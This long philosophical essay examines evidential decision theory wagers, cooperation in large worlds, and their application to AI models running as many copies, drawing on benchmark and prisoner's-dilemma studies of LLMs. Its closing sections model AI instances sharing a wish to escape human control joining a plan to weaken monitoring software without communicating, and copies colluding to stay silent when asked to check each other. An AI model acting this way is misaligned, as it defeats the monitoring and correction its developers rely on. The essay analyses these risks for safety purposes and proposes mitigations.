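The averaging works because each rescuer has her own wheel. But the success of a risky choice often depends on something that is the same for everyone. For example, doctors might have to choose between a proven treatment that saves one patient for certain and a new drug that has a 1/37 chance of working and saves 38 if it does. If the drug works, it works for every doctor, so if a million doctors choose alike, trying it saves either 38 million people or nobody. Under the square-root rule, the drug scores 167 and the proven treatment scores 1,000. The ratio is the same as for a single doctor, so the correlated agents don't change a cautious evidentialist's choice.

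Wilkinson addresses dependence of this kind with a theorem by Sergei Bernstein, which extends the law of large numbers to outcomes that aren't independent. The theorem requires the outcomes to have bounded variance and the correlation between any two of them to approach zero as they get further apart. He thinks both conditions are plausible in practice, because knowing the result of one agent's choice should barely help us predict results in distant parts of the universe.

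This is reasonable for local accidents like the weather on the day of a rescue. It is less reasonable for the drug, since similar patients may have the same biology however far apart they are. Many important risks have a shared part like this, such as whether a scientific theory is true or which kinds of creature can feel pain. An evidentialist can average over the local part but not the shared part. Wilkinson's argument therefore probably reduces the room for risk aversion under EDT without eliminating it.

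### Whether averaging helps the hedger

If EDT is correct, averaging over many agents can make the benefits of one-boxing more dependable. Suppose each of a million other agents is one percentage point more likely to take one box if the altruist does, and they otherwise decide independently. Then about 10,000 more of them will take one box, give or take several hundred, and many more people will almost certainly live.

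This doesn't help with the uncertainty that makes the wager necessary. Whether EDT is correct is a single fact, the same for every copy of the altruist, so the choice between theories resembles the drug rather than the roulette wheel. If a million copies each have 1% credence in EDT, it is still correct for all of them or for none, whereas about 10,000 of a million gamblers with independent 1% chances can expect to win.

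The same point limits one of Wilkinson's arguments for Fanaticism. Monton objects that people live only once, so they can't count on unlikely gambles to pay off over time. Wilkinson answers that, in morality, what matters is how the whole world goes, and that countless agents taking such gambles will do well collectively. This may be a good answer for separate gambles on outcomes, but it doesn't work for a gamble on the truth of EDT, since adding agents never gives the theory another chance to be true.

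An altruist can therefore be risk-averse about which theory is correct, even if she has little room under EDT to be risk-averse about anything else. To see how far this protects her, suppose she uses taking both boxes as the baseline under each theory. One-boxing then loses one life if CDT is correct and gains the full EDT stakes if EDT is correct. She weights that gain by the square of her credence in EDT, just as the cautious rescuer squared her chance of success.

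| Other agents | Credence in EDT needed, risk-neutral | Credence in EDT needed, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 31.9% |
| 1,025 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 297 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 880 trillion | 1 in 30 million |

With a million others, the moderate wager still succeeds at 1% credence. The extreme wager now needs a much higher credence, but the threshold still falls towards zero as the population grows. This kind of caution gives tiny credences less weight, but they can still decide the matter in a large enough universe. Ruling that out still requires a cut-off for tiny credences or a limit on the stakes.

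Wilkinson's result may also weaken the wager by lowering the altruist's credence in EDT. He notes that anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd can take his argument as a reason to reject EDT. If the altruist is sure that a rescuer may save one person for certain instead of spinning the wheel, and EDT implies otherwise, her credence in EDT should fall. A fall from 10% to 2% would raise the number of others she needs from 3 to 457 with one dose in box A, and from about 10,000 to about 55,000 with nine doses.

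## Finding what evidential reasoning recommends in practice

An altruist who follows EDT still has to work out what it recommends, and in most decisions it recommends the same act as CDT. If she is deciding whether to donate to a malaria charity, correlated agents who share her values only strengthen the case for donating. The wager changes her behaviour only when the evidence from an act and its effects favour different options. In Moral Newcomb, this conflict arises because of a predictor of a kind few people ever encounter.

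### Voting and cooperation with strangers

Voting is a more ordinary case where the two theories might disagree, because a single vote almost never changes a result but many votes together can. Suppose the altruist can spend an hour voting or doing charity work worth 1 unit of good, and a win for her side is worth a million units. She expects her side to lose by 60,000 votes, with a standard deviation of 20,000. If the margin is normally distributed, her vote has about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of deciding the election. Her vote's expected value is about 0.22 units, so CDT recommends the charity work.

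Now suppose that six million supporters of her side face the same choice, with δ = 0.01. If she votes, she can expect about 60,000 more supporters to vote. That would raise her side's chance of winning from 0.1% to 50%, which is worth almost 500,000 units, while the charity work given up is worth 60,000 units. EDT therefore recommends voting.

This result holds only if the votes are worth more together than separately and the correlated voters are mostly on her side. If each vote added only a 1 in 4.5 million chance, the 60,000 voters would gain about 13,000 units and lose 60,000. If four million of her opponents are correlated with her to the same degree, 40,000 of them vote too, and her side's chance rises only to 2.3%. That increase is worth about 21,000 units, but the 100,000 extra voters give up 100,000 units of work, so EDT again recommends the same choice as CDT.

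The theories can also disagree about whether an altruist should cooperate with a stranger. If the two will meet again, or if other people are watching, CDT may recommend cooperation for the sake of future benefits. If they have the same values, they have nothing to compromise over. So suppose they have different values, will never meet again, and are not being watched. Each can act on their own values, which yields 10 units for those values, or compromise, which yields 7 units for their own values and 7 for the other person's. Under CDT, the altruist loses 3 units by compromising. Under EDT, she also gains 7δ units in expectation, where δ is the probability that the stranger compromises if she does, minus the probability that the stranger compromises if she doesn't. EDT therefore recommends compromising only if δ is above three sevenths, or about 43%.

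Few strangers are that similar. In the earlier statistical model, δ was only one third even for someone with no idea what other people do. Nguyen and Aldred (2024) observe in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that many people accept cooperation with a near-copy but consider the question mostly philosophical, since such dilemmas rarely or never arise in real life.

### Compromise in a large universe

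A large universe could make these dilemmas common, because it may contain many similar agents with different values. This is the idea behind ECL. The agents can't communicate or enforce an agreement, and they don't need to simulate one another. As Lukas Gloor explains in his first essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent should help whichever value system she is best placed to help. Her doing so is evidence that similar agents do the same, including those best placed to help her own, who don't have to be the agents she helps.

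Suppose N other agents share the altruist's values and N hold another value system, and each has the same two options as before. Let δ(own) be her correlation with the first group and δ(other) her correlation with the second. If she compromises, her values lose 3 units directly and another 3Nδ(own) because agents like her are more likely to compromise too. They gain 7Nδ(other) from the second group. EDT therefore recommends the compromise when:

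7Nδ(other) > 3(1 + Nδ(own))

With δ(own) at 1%, δ(other) must be above 0.86% if N is 100, above 0.47% if N is 1,000, and above 0.43% if N is a million. For large N, the condition depends on the ratio of δ(other) to δ(own), which must exceed three sevenths. The table shows the results for a million agents of each kind.

| δ(other) | Gain from the other group | Loss from compromising, including by her own group | EDT recommends | Credence in EDT needed to compromise |
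|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 | 30,003 | Compromise | 0.0075% |
| 0.8% | 56,000 | 30,003 | Compromise | 0.012% |
| 0.4% | 28,000 | 30,003 | Own values | Theories agree |
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 30,003 | Own values | Theories agree |

CDT favours acting on her own values by 3 units in every row. In the first two rows, the wager gives a hedger a strong reason to compromise. In the last two, EDT also favours acting on her own values, by thousands of units, so the wager doesn't change what she does.

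Treutlein makes the same comparison using an agent's beliefs about who else exists. Each agent in his model has a type, which covers her values and circumstances, and she assigns a probability to each type another agent might be. When there are many agents, a compromise benefits her if the gains she expects from other types' cooperation exceed the losses she expects from her own type's cooperation. In the example, this requires a probability above 30% that another agent holds the other values. Lower probabilities can represent doubts about whether those agents are similar enough to cooperate.

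The gains in such models can come from diminishing returns. If the value produced is the square root of the resources spent, 100 units of resources produce 10 units of value when spent on one value system, or about 7 for each of two when split evenly. Both sides therefore do better if everyone splits their resources than if everyone spends them only on their own values.

With more than two options, the agents also have to choose among compromises. Oesterheld argued that to get the full benefit, they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Otherwise, one agent might give up two units of value A to produce one of B, while another gives up two units of B to produce one of A. If both stopped, there would be one more unit of each.

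How to set the weights is less clear. Treutlein objects to rescaling each value system by its variance, because this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without a deal. But nobody bargains in ECL, so it is unclear what "without a deal" means. The solution can also be unstable, because some agents may do better by forming a smaller compromise among themselves.

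### When correlation depends on shared values

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks it probably shouldn't change what advanced superintelligences do either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect their decisions to correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't.

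If he is right, the altruist is probably in one of the last two rows of the table. With δ(own) at 1% and δ(other) at 0.1%, her values lose about 23,000 units more from compromising than they gain, so she has no reason to compromise even if she is fully convinced of EDT. A larger universe wouldn't change this, because the losses from her own group grow at the same rate as the gains from the other.

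Jim Buhler gives one reason to expect this pattern in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, an essay he wrote in 2023 and no longer fully endorses. He argues that two agents are correlated only if they accept the same decision theory, process information in similar ways and have compatible evidence. When two agents meet all these conditions, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which also tends to produce shared values. He compares this with biology, where two animals that look and behave the same are usually related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same traits.

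Buhler's example is a woman who has just eaten lunch and must choose whether to cooperate with herself before lunch or with a random agent elsewhere in the universe who accepts superrationality. Her earlier self does seem far more likely to decide as she does, but the example compares one near-copy with one stranger. ECL depends on the total for each group, and strangers with other values could far outnumber near-copies.

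The link between values and reasoning strengthens the wager but weakens the case for ECL. It is the best reason to think that most of the altruist's correlated agents are good twins, which raises the stakes for EDT. But it also makes compromise with other value systems less likely to be worthwhile. An altruist who accepts the link may therefore have an excellent reason to follow EDT, yet find that it rarely disagrees with CDT outside cases like Moral Newcomb or the election.

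### Replies to the objection

Gloor's first essay assumes that values and ways of making decisions vary independently. His evidence is that people in the effective altruism movement who share values often disagree about decision theory, and vice versa. This shows that people can share one without sharing the other, but it doesn't establish that the correlations are equally strong. Gloor calls the assumption "far from trivial", and says it may be extremely rare for two people to reason similarly enough to justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

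A better reply is that the altruist can compromise partially, giving the other value system less than an equal share. Suppose value is the square root of resources, there are very many agents in each group, and δ(other) is a tenth of δ(own). Everyone then does best by giving about 1% of their resources to the other value system. The gain is equivalent to having 1% more resources, whereas with equal correlations it would be equivalent to having twice as many. So DiGiovanni's objection doesn't rule out all compromise, but with only one other group the gain hardly justifies the effort of working out what to give. Treutlein likewise finds that gains shrink roughly with the square of the probability of meeting the other type. They shrink more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

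Many small groups can make up for weak correlations. Suppose there are a hundred other value systems, all equally common and each correlated a tenth as strongly with the altruist as her own group is. She then does best to spend half her resources on her own values and 0.5% on each of the others. If everyone does the same, the benefit is again equivalent to doubling their resources. In a conversation reported by Nguyen and Aldred, Oesterheld estimated that acting on ECL is worth as much to him as multiplying his resources, and those of correlated agents with his values, by 1.5 to 5. With a single other group, even a multiplier of 1.5 would require δ(other) to be about 71% of δ(own). With many groups, much weaker correlations are enough, but the altruist then has to know what each group wants.

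Nguyen and Aldred, who wrote before DiGiovanni's essay, also argue that the relevant choice may be more general. They suggest that agents could commit to doing their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. This commitment looks much the same to agents with different values and opportunities, so if one agent makes it, that could be good evidence that others do too.

A commenter on their essay replied that intending to help others is different from making one's future self do it. When the altruist later has an opportunity to help that requires a sacrifice, her decision may be evidence only about agents facing that kind of opportunity, rather than everyone who once considered the commitment. She could make the commitment more binding, for example by spending time among people with different values. But the more specific her plan becomes, the fewer agents are in a similar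 position. The general commitment therefore supports ECL only if agents who make it mostly keep it.

### What distant agents want and what they can infer

High stakes under EDT are a reason to follow it, but they don't determine which act it favours. If the altruist can't tell whether δ(other) is 0.2% or 0.8%, the stakes in the example could be 16,000 units for her own values or 26,000 for the compromise. More agents would increase both figures but wouldn't help her tell which is correct.

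To act on ECL, she also has to know whose values to serve. Buhler argues that the values of correlated agents are unlikely to be typical of superrational agents, because only certain histories lead someone to decide as she does. Predicting those values would take simulations far beyond anyone's abilities. Oesterheld thinks we have some evidence about them, but acknowledges that it seems impractical to work out whether ECL favours or opposes mass surveillance, abortion, marijuana legalisation or the death penalty. So ECL may not help the altruist decide how to vote, even if EDT gives her a reason to do so.

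The other agents have the same difficulty, and under EDT their mistakes matter more than hers, because her values benefit only when distant agents identify them correctly. Suppose the correlations are both 1%, and an agent who compromises has probability q of choosing to help her values. Her expected gain falls from 70,000 to 70,000q, so q must be above about 43%. Her own accuracy matters mainly as evidence of theirs, since if she guesses carelessly, similar agents probably do too.

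Gloor (2018), in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, describes a related mistake he calls "superrationalizing", in which an agent thinks she is following a rule that benefits everyone but has chosen it because it suits her own position. For example, people with popular values may decide that a rough compromise is good enough, since almost any rough compromise will benefit them. Agents with unusual values don't have that reason and will probably choose a different rule, so the first group's choice is weaker evidence about what these agents will choose than it appears.

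It can also be unclear which act of a distant agent corresponds to hers. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden tries to define analogous acts for agents with very different options, and derives a formula for when two groups can both benefit. Correlation may also not be mutual. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie, whose choice is evidence about her own. If Bob follows the same rule, he helps Alice. If a distant superintelligence already knows what Alice will do, it may learn nothing new from her choice, and it then has no evidential reason to help her.

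Because of these difficulties, most proposals favour acts that many value systems would approve of. Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and ensuring that our descendants, who will understand the problem better, take part in ECL. He also thinks that ECL makes some moral advocacy less useful, because an agent who promotes her own values should expect similar agents to promote competing ones. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) suggest building AI systems that cooperate with other value systems, which could benefit many distant agents even if nobody knows exactly who they are. Gloor proposes helping other value systems when doing so requires little sacrifice, and not harming them for small gains.

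These rules require much less knowledge than an exact compromise would. They also have ordinary causal benefits, as Gloor says of his own rules, so someone who accepts CDT may follow them anyway. The wager makes a practical difference only if ECL justifies larger sacrifices than CDT does, and larger sacrifices require more confidence about what distant agents want.

### Wagers for acting on ECL

Treutlein's three wagers are meant to support acting on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a form of superrational cooperation, despite uncertainty about it. ECL requires a large universe, correlated agents with different values, and a decision theory that takes non-causal correlations into account. One can try to construct a wager for each assumption, but the example shows that these wagers don't all work equally well.

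Suppose that if all three hold, there are a million agents of each kind and both correlations are 1%. Compromising then gains the altruist's values 39,997 units. If the universe is small and contains no correlated agents, she loses only 3 units by compromising. She should therefore compromise if a large universe is more than about 0.0075% likely. The same threshold applies to her credence in EDT, because she also loses 3 units under CDT.

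The assumption about different values is harder to support in this way. Buhler cites Treutlein for a possible wager on it, but mentions that Gloor has raised seemingly compelling arguments against that wager. In the example, suppose EDT is correct and the universe is large, but only agents who share the altruist's values are correlated with her. Compromising then loses 30,003 units, because these agents all give up something and get nothing back. For compromising to be worthwhile, she needs to be about 43% confident that agents with other values are equally correlated with her. If there were a thousand of those agents for every one who shares her values, she would need only 0.043% confidence.

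Even if all three assumptions hold, she still needs to know whom to help. A wager works when being right about one possibility matters much more than being right about another, and rival guesses about what distant agents want usually don't differ in this way. If the agents in the example had to choose between two equally likely guesses about whose values to serve, they would help her half the time, which is just enough to make the compromise worthwhile. With three equally likely guesses, they would help her a third of the time, and EDT would recommend that she act on her own values, as CDT does.

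## Applying the wager to AI agents that run as many copies

The hardest questions about distant agents are who they are and what they want. A widely used AI model has correlated agents much closer to it, because its developer trains one set of *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt, and runs them in thousands or millions of separate conversations. Each running copy is an *instance*. Without any assumptions about aliens or the far future, an instance choosing between the boxes has good reason to think that other instances exist, will work through the problem much as it does, and share many of its values.

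Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that many people have regarded evidential reasoning about similar players as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to humans. They think it suits AI agents much better, because several agents may use the same module to make decisions. Models from different companies also make similar errors and strategic choices, so an instance's correlated agents may include other companies' models, though presumably with a lower δ.

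Shared training also removes much of the doubt about evil twins. Training probably gave all the instances the same values, so an instance can expect most of its copies to be good twins *by its own standards*, even if those standards are terrible. The main exception is a goal that comes from the user. If one instance bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, and each cares only about its own user's gain, they are evil twins in that negotiation. Values can also differ between models from one company. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, covers the general-access models and doesn't fully fit some specialised ones.

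### A million instances and a thousand recorded runs

Suppose a million other instances each face their own Moral Newcomb problem. One instance starts with no idea what fraction will take one box, then learns how 1,000 earlier runs chose. In the statistical model used earlier for people, δ is then only 1/1,003, but Nδ is still 997. EDT's stakes are therefore 8.8 × 998, or about 8,780 lives, against one life for CDT. The next table varies the number of recorded runs.

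| Recorded runs the instance knows about | δ | Nδ for a million instances | Credence in EDT needed to one-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 333,333 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 997 | 0.011% |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | 9.4% |

Once more than a few runs have been recorded, Nδ is roughly the number of instances whose choices are unknown divided by the number whose choices are known. A developer with logs of ten million runs learns almost nothing from one more. An instance that has never seen the logs can learn much from its own choice, so the wager may be strong for the model even if it is weak for someone who has studied the model.

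Identical weights don't guarantee any correlation. Developers usually add randomness when a model generates text, so two instances can respond differently to the same prompt. With this randomness, as with people, δ is zero if an instance knows exactly what fraction of runs take one box. Without it, instances with the same prompt should nearly always choose alike, and an instance that doesn't yet know what it will choose has a δ close to 1 with each of the others.

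Functional decision theory (FDT) is less sensitive to the logs, because under FDT it matters only whether the instances run the same decision procedure. A million instances with the same weights and prompt arguably do. FDT's stakes would then be about 8.8 million lives however many earlier runs the instance knew about, and a credence in FDT of about 1 in 8.8 million would be enough. So for AI copies, the FDT version of the wager may be stronger.

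### Different prompts and causal links between copies

N should include only the instances that face a similar choice, and most instances of a popular model are doing something else. If only one in a thousand of the million instances faces such a choice, Nδ in the example with 1,000 recorded runs falls from 997 to about 1, and the instance needs 5.4% credence in EDT. Kundu and colleagues point out that two instances are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Small changes in wording can matter too. In their experiments, some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different two players were instead of how similar they were.

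Copies can also affect one another. An instance may leave notes in a shared file, or write text that later becomes training data. CDT counts this influence, just as it counts the altruist's influence on future people who follow the altruist's example before their predictors make a forecast. Each extra one-boxer saves 8.8 lives, so if an instance's example produces more than about 0.11 extra one-boxers on average, CDT itself recommends taking one box, and the instance doesn't need the wager to justify that choice.

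The predictor may even be a copy. Anyone with access to a model can forecast its choice by running it on the same prompt beforehand, which makes Newcomb's problem less fanciful for AI than for people. But the instance may then be unable to tell whether it is the test run or the real one. In the test run, taking one box causes the predictor to put in ten doses, which the later run will collect whatever it chooses. In the real run, taking one box loses a dose. If s is the probability that this is the test run, CDT favours one box when:

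10s > 1 − s

This holds when s is above 1/11 (about 9.1%). At even odds, by CDT's calculation, taking one box saves 4.5 more lives on average. The argument works only if the instance cares about patients in the later run, as an altruist would.

### Which decision theory models favour

The main source of evidence is a set of questions, now known as DTBench, that Oesterheld and several coauthors published in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's, most of them by Oesterheld. The 407 questions with objectively correct answers test whether a model can reason about decision theory, and the other 130 test its attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

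In the 2024 paper, models that scored better on the first kind of question were also more likely to one-box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an online post summarising the result, adds that one-boxing also correlated with general ability, as measured by a broad knowledge test and by users' votes between rival models. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.7, which again found that more capable models had attitudes "more favorable to EDT".

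Despite these attitudes, Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked directly, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report. The commentary suggests that the model may lean towards something like FDT, which a test designed to separate EDT from CDT would detect only indirectly. Members of the DTBench team replied that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the benchmark's questions, so the trend fits either theory equally well.

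A breakdown by Emery Cooper gives limited support to the FDT explanation. Over repeated runs, Cooper found 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, after setting aside 16 that also tested something else. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of the 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain those disagreements. The two theories clearly give different answers about a decision problem on only two. Most of the disagreements with EDT therefore look like ordinary inconsistency or some remaining sympathy for CDT.

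One of the questions that Cooper set aside shows how hard attitudes are to measure. The question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer if it notices that her new agent will behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the causalist answer, but someone could give that answer for reasons unrelated to decision theory.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports early-2026 tests of why models one-box. The problems included a Newcomb problem with altered numbers, the Smoking Lesion and Sleeping Beauty. The models took one box, chose to smoke and gave heads a probability of one third. One-boxing and smoking together fit FDT, and also fit EDT if the tickle defence works. If the models do reason evidentially, answering one third exposes them to the pair of bets on which Beauty loses $2 however the coin lands.

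A model with more than 50% credence in EDT or FDT hardly needs a wager to take one box. But a multiple-choice answer isn't a measure of credence, and a model could take one box because it is hedging, because it accepts EDT, or because it is repeating a view common in its training data. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would have to measure the credence separately and then vary only the number of copies.

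### How models play against similar opponents

Kundu and colleagues tested choices more directly by putting nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level. Telling a model that the similarity is 100% comes close to telling it that it is playing against a copy.

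| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Move more gradually from defecting to cooperating |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also moves from defecting at 0% to cooperating at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), and never above that |
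| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. A simple calculation suggests this range is reasonable. Suppose both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. For a player who cares only about its own points, the advantage of cooperating under EDT is 2δ − 1, so δ must be above 50% for cooperating to be better. The models' written reasoning shows two ways of converting the similarity score into δ. The most common assumption was that the other player would make the same choice with the stated probability and otherwise defect, which makes δ equal to the score and cooperating better above 50%. Occasionally, the assumption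 was that the other player would otherwise do the *opposite*, which makes δ twice the score minus one and cooperating better only above 75%.

Kundu and colleagues build the first reading into a general theory. In their model, a player who considers switching strategy expects each similar player to switch too with probability b, and otherwise to keep their current strategy. When b is 0, this gives the Nash equilibrium of standard game theory, in which nobody gains by switching alone. When b is 1, the players choose as exact copies should under EDT. When b is above one half, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium in their prisoner's dilemma. The same threshold holds in their public goods game, which has more than two players, but cooperation was much harder for the models there.

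The experiment doesn't test the wager. With these payoffs, CDT favours defecting by 1 point and EDT favours cooperating by at most 1, so a selfish agent hedging between the two theories needs over 50% credence in EDT to cooperate, even against a perfect copy. An altruist who valued both players' points equally would cooperate under either theory, because cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other player does.

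The models' reasons mostly matched their choices. Kundu and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Concern for the model's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning became more common as the stated similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't control, and it defected even at 100% similarity. Similar models may take one box in Newcomb's problem, as the online tests suggest, but that choice doesn't reliably carry over to a game against a near-copy.

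Models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, yet when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

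In another test, five models rated their own similarity to one another after seeing each other's answers and explanations. They gave ratings between 62% and 99%, even on very hard exam questions where their answers often differed. When the models then played with similarity scores based on their actual agreement on that exam, they defected almost every time and averaged 1.02 points. With scores based on their own ratings, they averaged 1.62 points. An instance applying the wager would have to estimate δ itself, and these results suggest that it would often overestimate δ, and so overestimate Nδ by the same factor.

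Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the other player was the same model. This fits the definition of a correlated agent, since shared weights matter only as evidence of shared choices.

### The developer's choice and the model's

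A developer deciding how a model should reason is in a different position from the model, because her decision *causes* what every instance does. The table compares the two positions for a million instances in Moral Newcomb.

| Who decides | EDT's stakes | CDT's stakes | Credence in EDT needed to favour one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance that knows of 1,000 earlier runs | About 8,780 lives, for one box | 1 life, for two boxes | 0.011% |
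| The developer, if the predictors will examine the finished model | 8.8 million lives, for one box | 8.8 million lives, for one box | None |
| The developer, if the predictors have already forecast what she will train | 8.8 million lives, for one box | 1 million lives, for two boxes | 10.2% |

In the second row, even a developer who is certain of CDT should train the model to take one box. Her training decision determines what the predictors find, and so how many doses they put in the boxes. She would be training the model to make a choice she would reject if she faced a full box herself.

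In the third row, the boxes are already full or empty, and the two theories disagree again. Copies favour EDT only when the decider's link to them is evidential, and here the developer controls all million instances. The stakes are therefore a million times larger under both theories, and the threshold is the same 10.2% as for a single person with no correlated agents. Other developers who reason as she does could still lower it.

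*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a standard close to the developer's, which is to judge a decision theory by how well a population does when everyone in it has to follow that theory. By this standard, a new theory called personal decision theory is optimal under certain assumptions. This standard may be a good way to choose a policy for a million instances, but it doesn't follow that a single instance should act on the same theory. A causalist instance can agree that the policy is best for the population and still believe that breaking it would save an extra life.

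Comparing policies doesn't always favour EDT either. In XOR Blackmail, EDT recommends paying, although agents who would pay do worse on average. A developer who expected blackmailers to study her model would want it to refuse. She would also want it to one-box in Moral Newcomb, and FDT recommends both choices.

A developer can also limit what any such reasoning may decide. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Anthropic's stated reason is that training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, which people need to correct before they spread. A mistake about decision theory shared by a million instances would affect a million decisions. Under this policy, no instance should act on an argument that copies could do great good by acting together against oversight,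 however high the stakes under EDT. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to the document.

### Cooperation with people and collusion among copies

MacAskill and colleagues direct their argument at an altruist, but it requires only an agent that cares about outcomes wherever its copies are, whether those outcomes are good or bad. Suppose 1,000 instances share a wish to escape human control, and each can try to weaken the software that monitors it. The plan needs several hundred participants. Success would advance their shared aim by 10,000 units, and each attempt sets it back by 1 unit. One instance thinks success is 5% likely if it holds back and 20% likely if it joins, almost entirely because joining would be evidence that about 150 more copies will join. Its own attempt has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of determining whether the plan succeeds.

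CDT favours holding back by 0.9 units, while EDT favours joining by 1,349 units (1,500 from the higher chance of success minus 151 for the extra attempts). An agent that hedges between the two theories joins if its credence in EDT is above about 0.07%. The copies don't need to communicate, so a developer who monitored only communication between them would find nothing.

Now suppose the instances' goal is for people to stay in control, and the monitoring software has a fault that the developer will investigate only if several hundred instances report it. With the same numbers, the threshold is again 0.07%, and an instance that hedges between the two theories reports the fault.

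Evidential reasoning might also help people reach agreements with a model whose values differ from theirs. Suppose a developer promises to spend 10 units on a model's own goals if the model reports its mistakes, and reporting sets those goals back by 1 unit. She tests some instances first and spends the 10 units only if they report. The tests are over by the time another instance faces the choice in real use, so under CDT it should stay silent and save the unit. Under EDT it should report if δ, here the amount by which its own reporting raises the probability that the tested copies reported, is above 10%. If δ is 50%, a hedger reports at any credence in EDT above 20%. Such an agreement works only if the tests resemble real use closely enough for the model's behavior in one to be evidence about its behavior in the other.

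The same disposition can undermine supervision. A developer might ask two copies to check each other's work and reward them as in the prisoner's dilemma above, so that each does better by reporting the other's faults whatever the other does. Both report under CDT, but under EDT both stay silent if they care only about their own rewards and δ is above 50%. The behavior Kundu and colleagues measured as cooperation would then be collusion against the developer, and GPT 5.4 mini's refusal to cooperate would be the safer response. They warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and that widespread similarity can make many systems fail at once. It is somewhat reassuring that every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity.

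On balance, the wager probably adds more to the danger than to the benefit. A model whose goal is to help people usually has other reasons to report a fault, including instructions to do so, and it can discuss the problem openly with its developer. Copies with harmful goals have to hide their plans, so they benefit more from being able to coordinate without communicating. The wager is most likely to do more good than harm in models whose values differ only moderately from ours, since they may keep an agreement that a causalist would break. Developers can't use tests like DTBench to find out which kind of model they have, because these tests measure how a model reasons, not what its goals are.

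A developer worried about collusion can try to lower δ by varying the prompts, letting instances see records of earlier runs, or having a different model do the monitoring. A different monitoring model may be less effective than it looks, because models rated even other companies' models as highly similar after reading their explanations. Kundu and colleagues add that someone could manipulate deployed agents with made-up similarity scores, and advise against using scores that nobody can verify.
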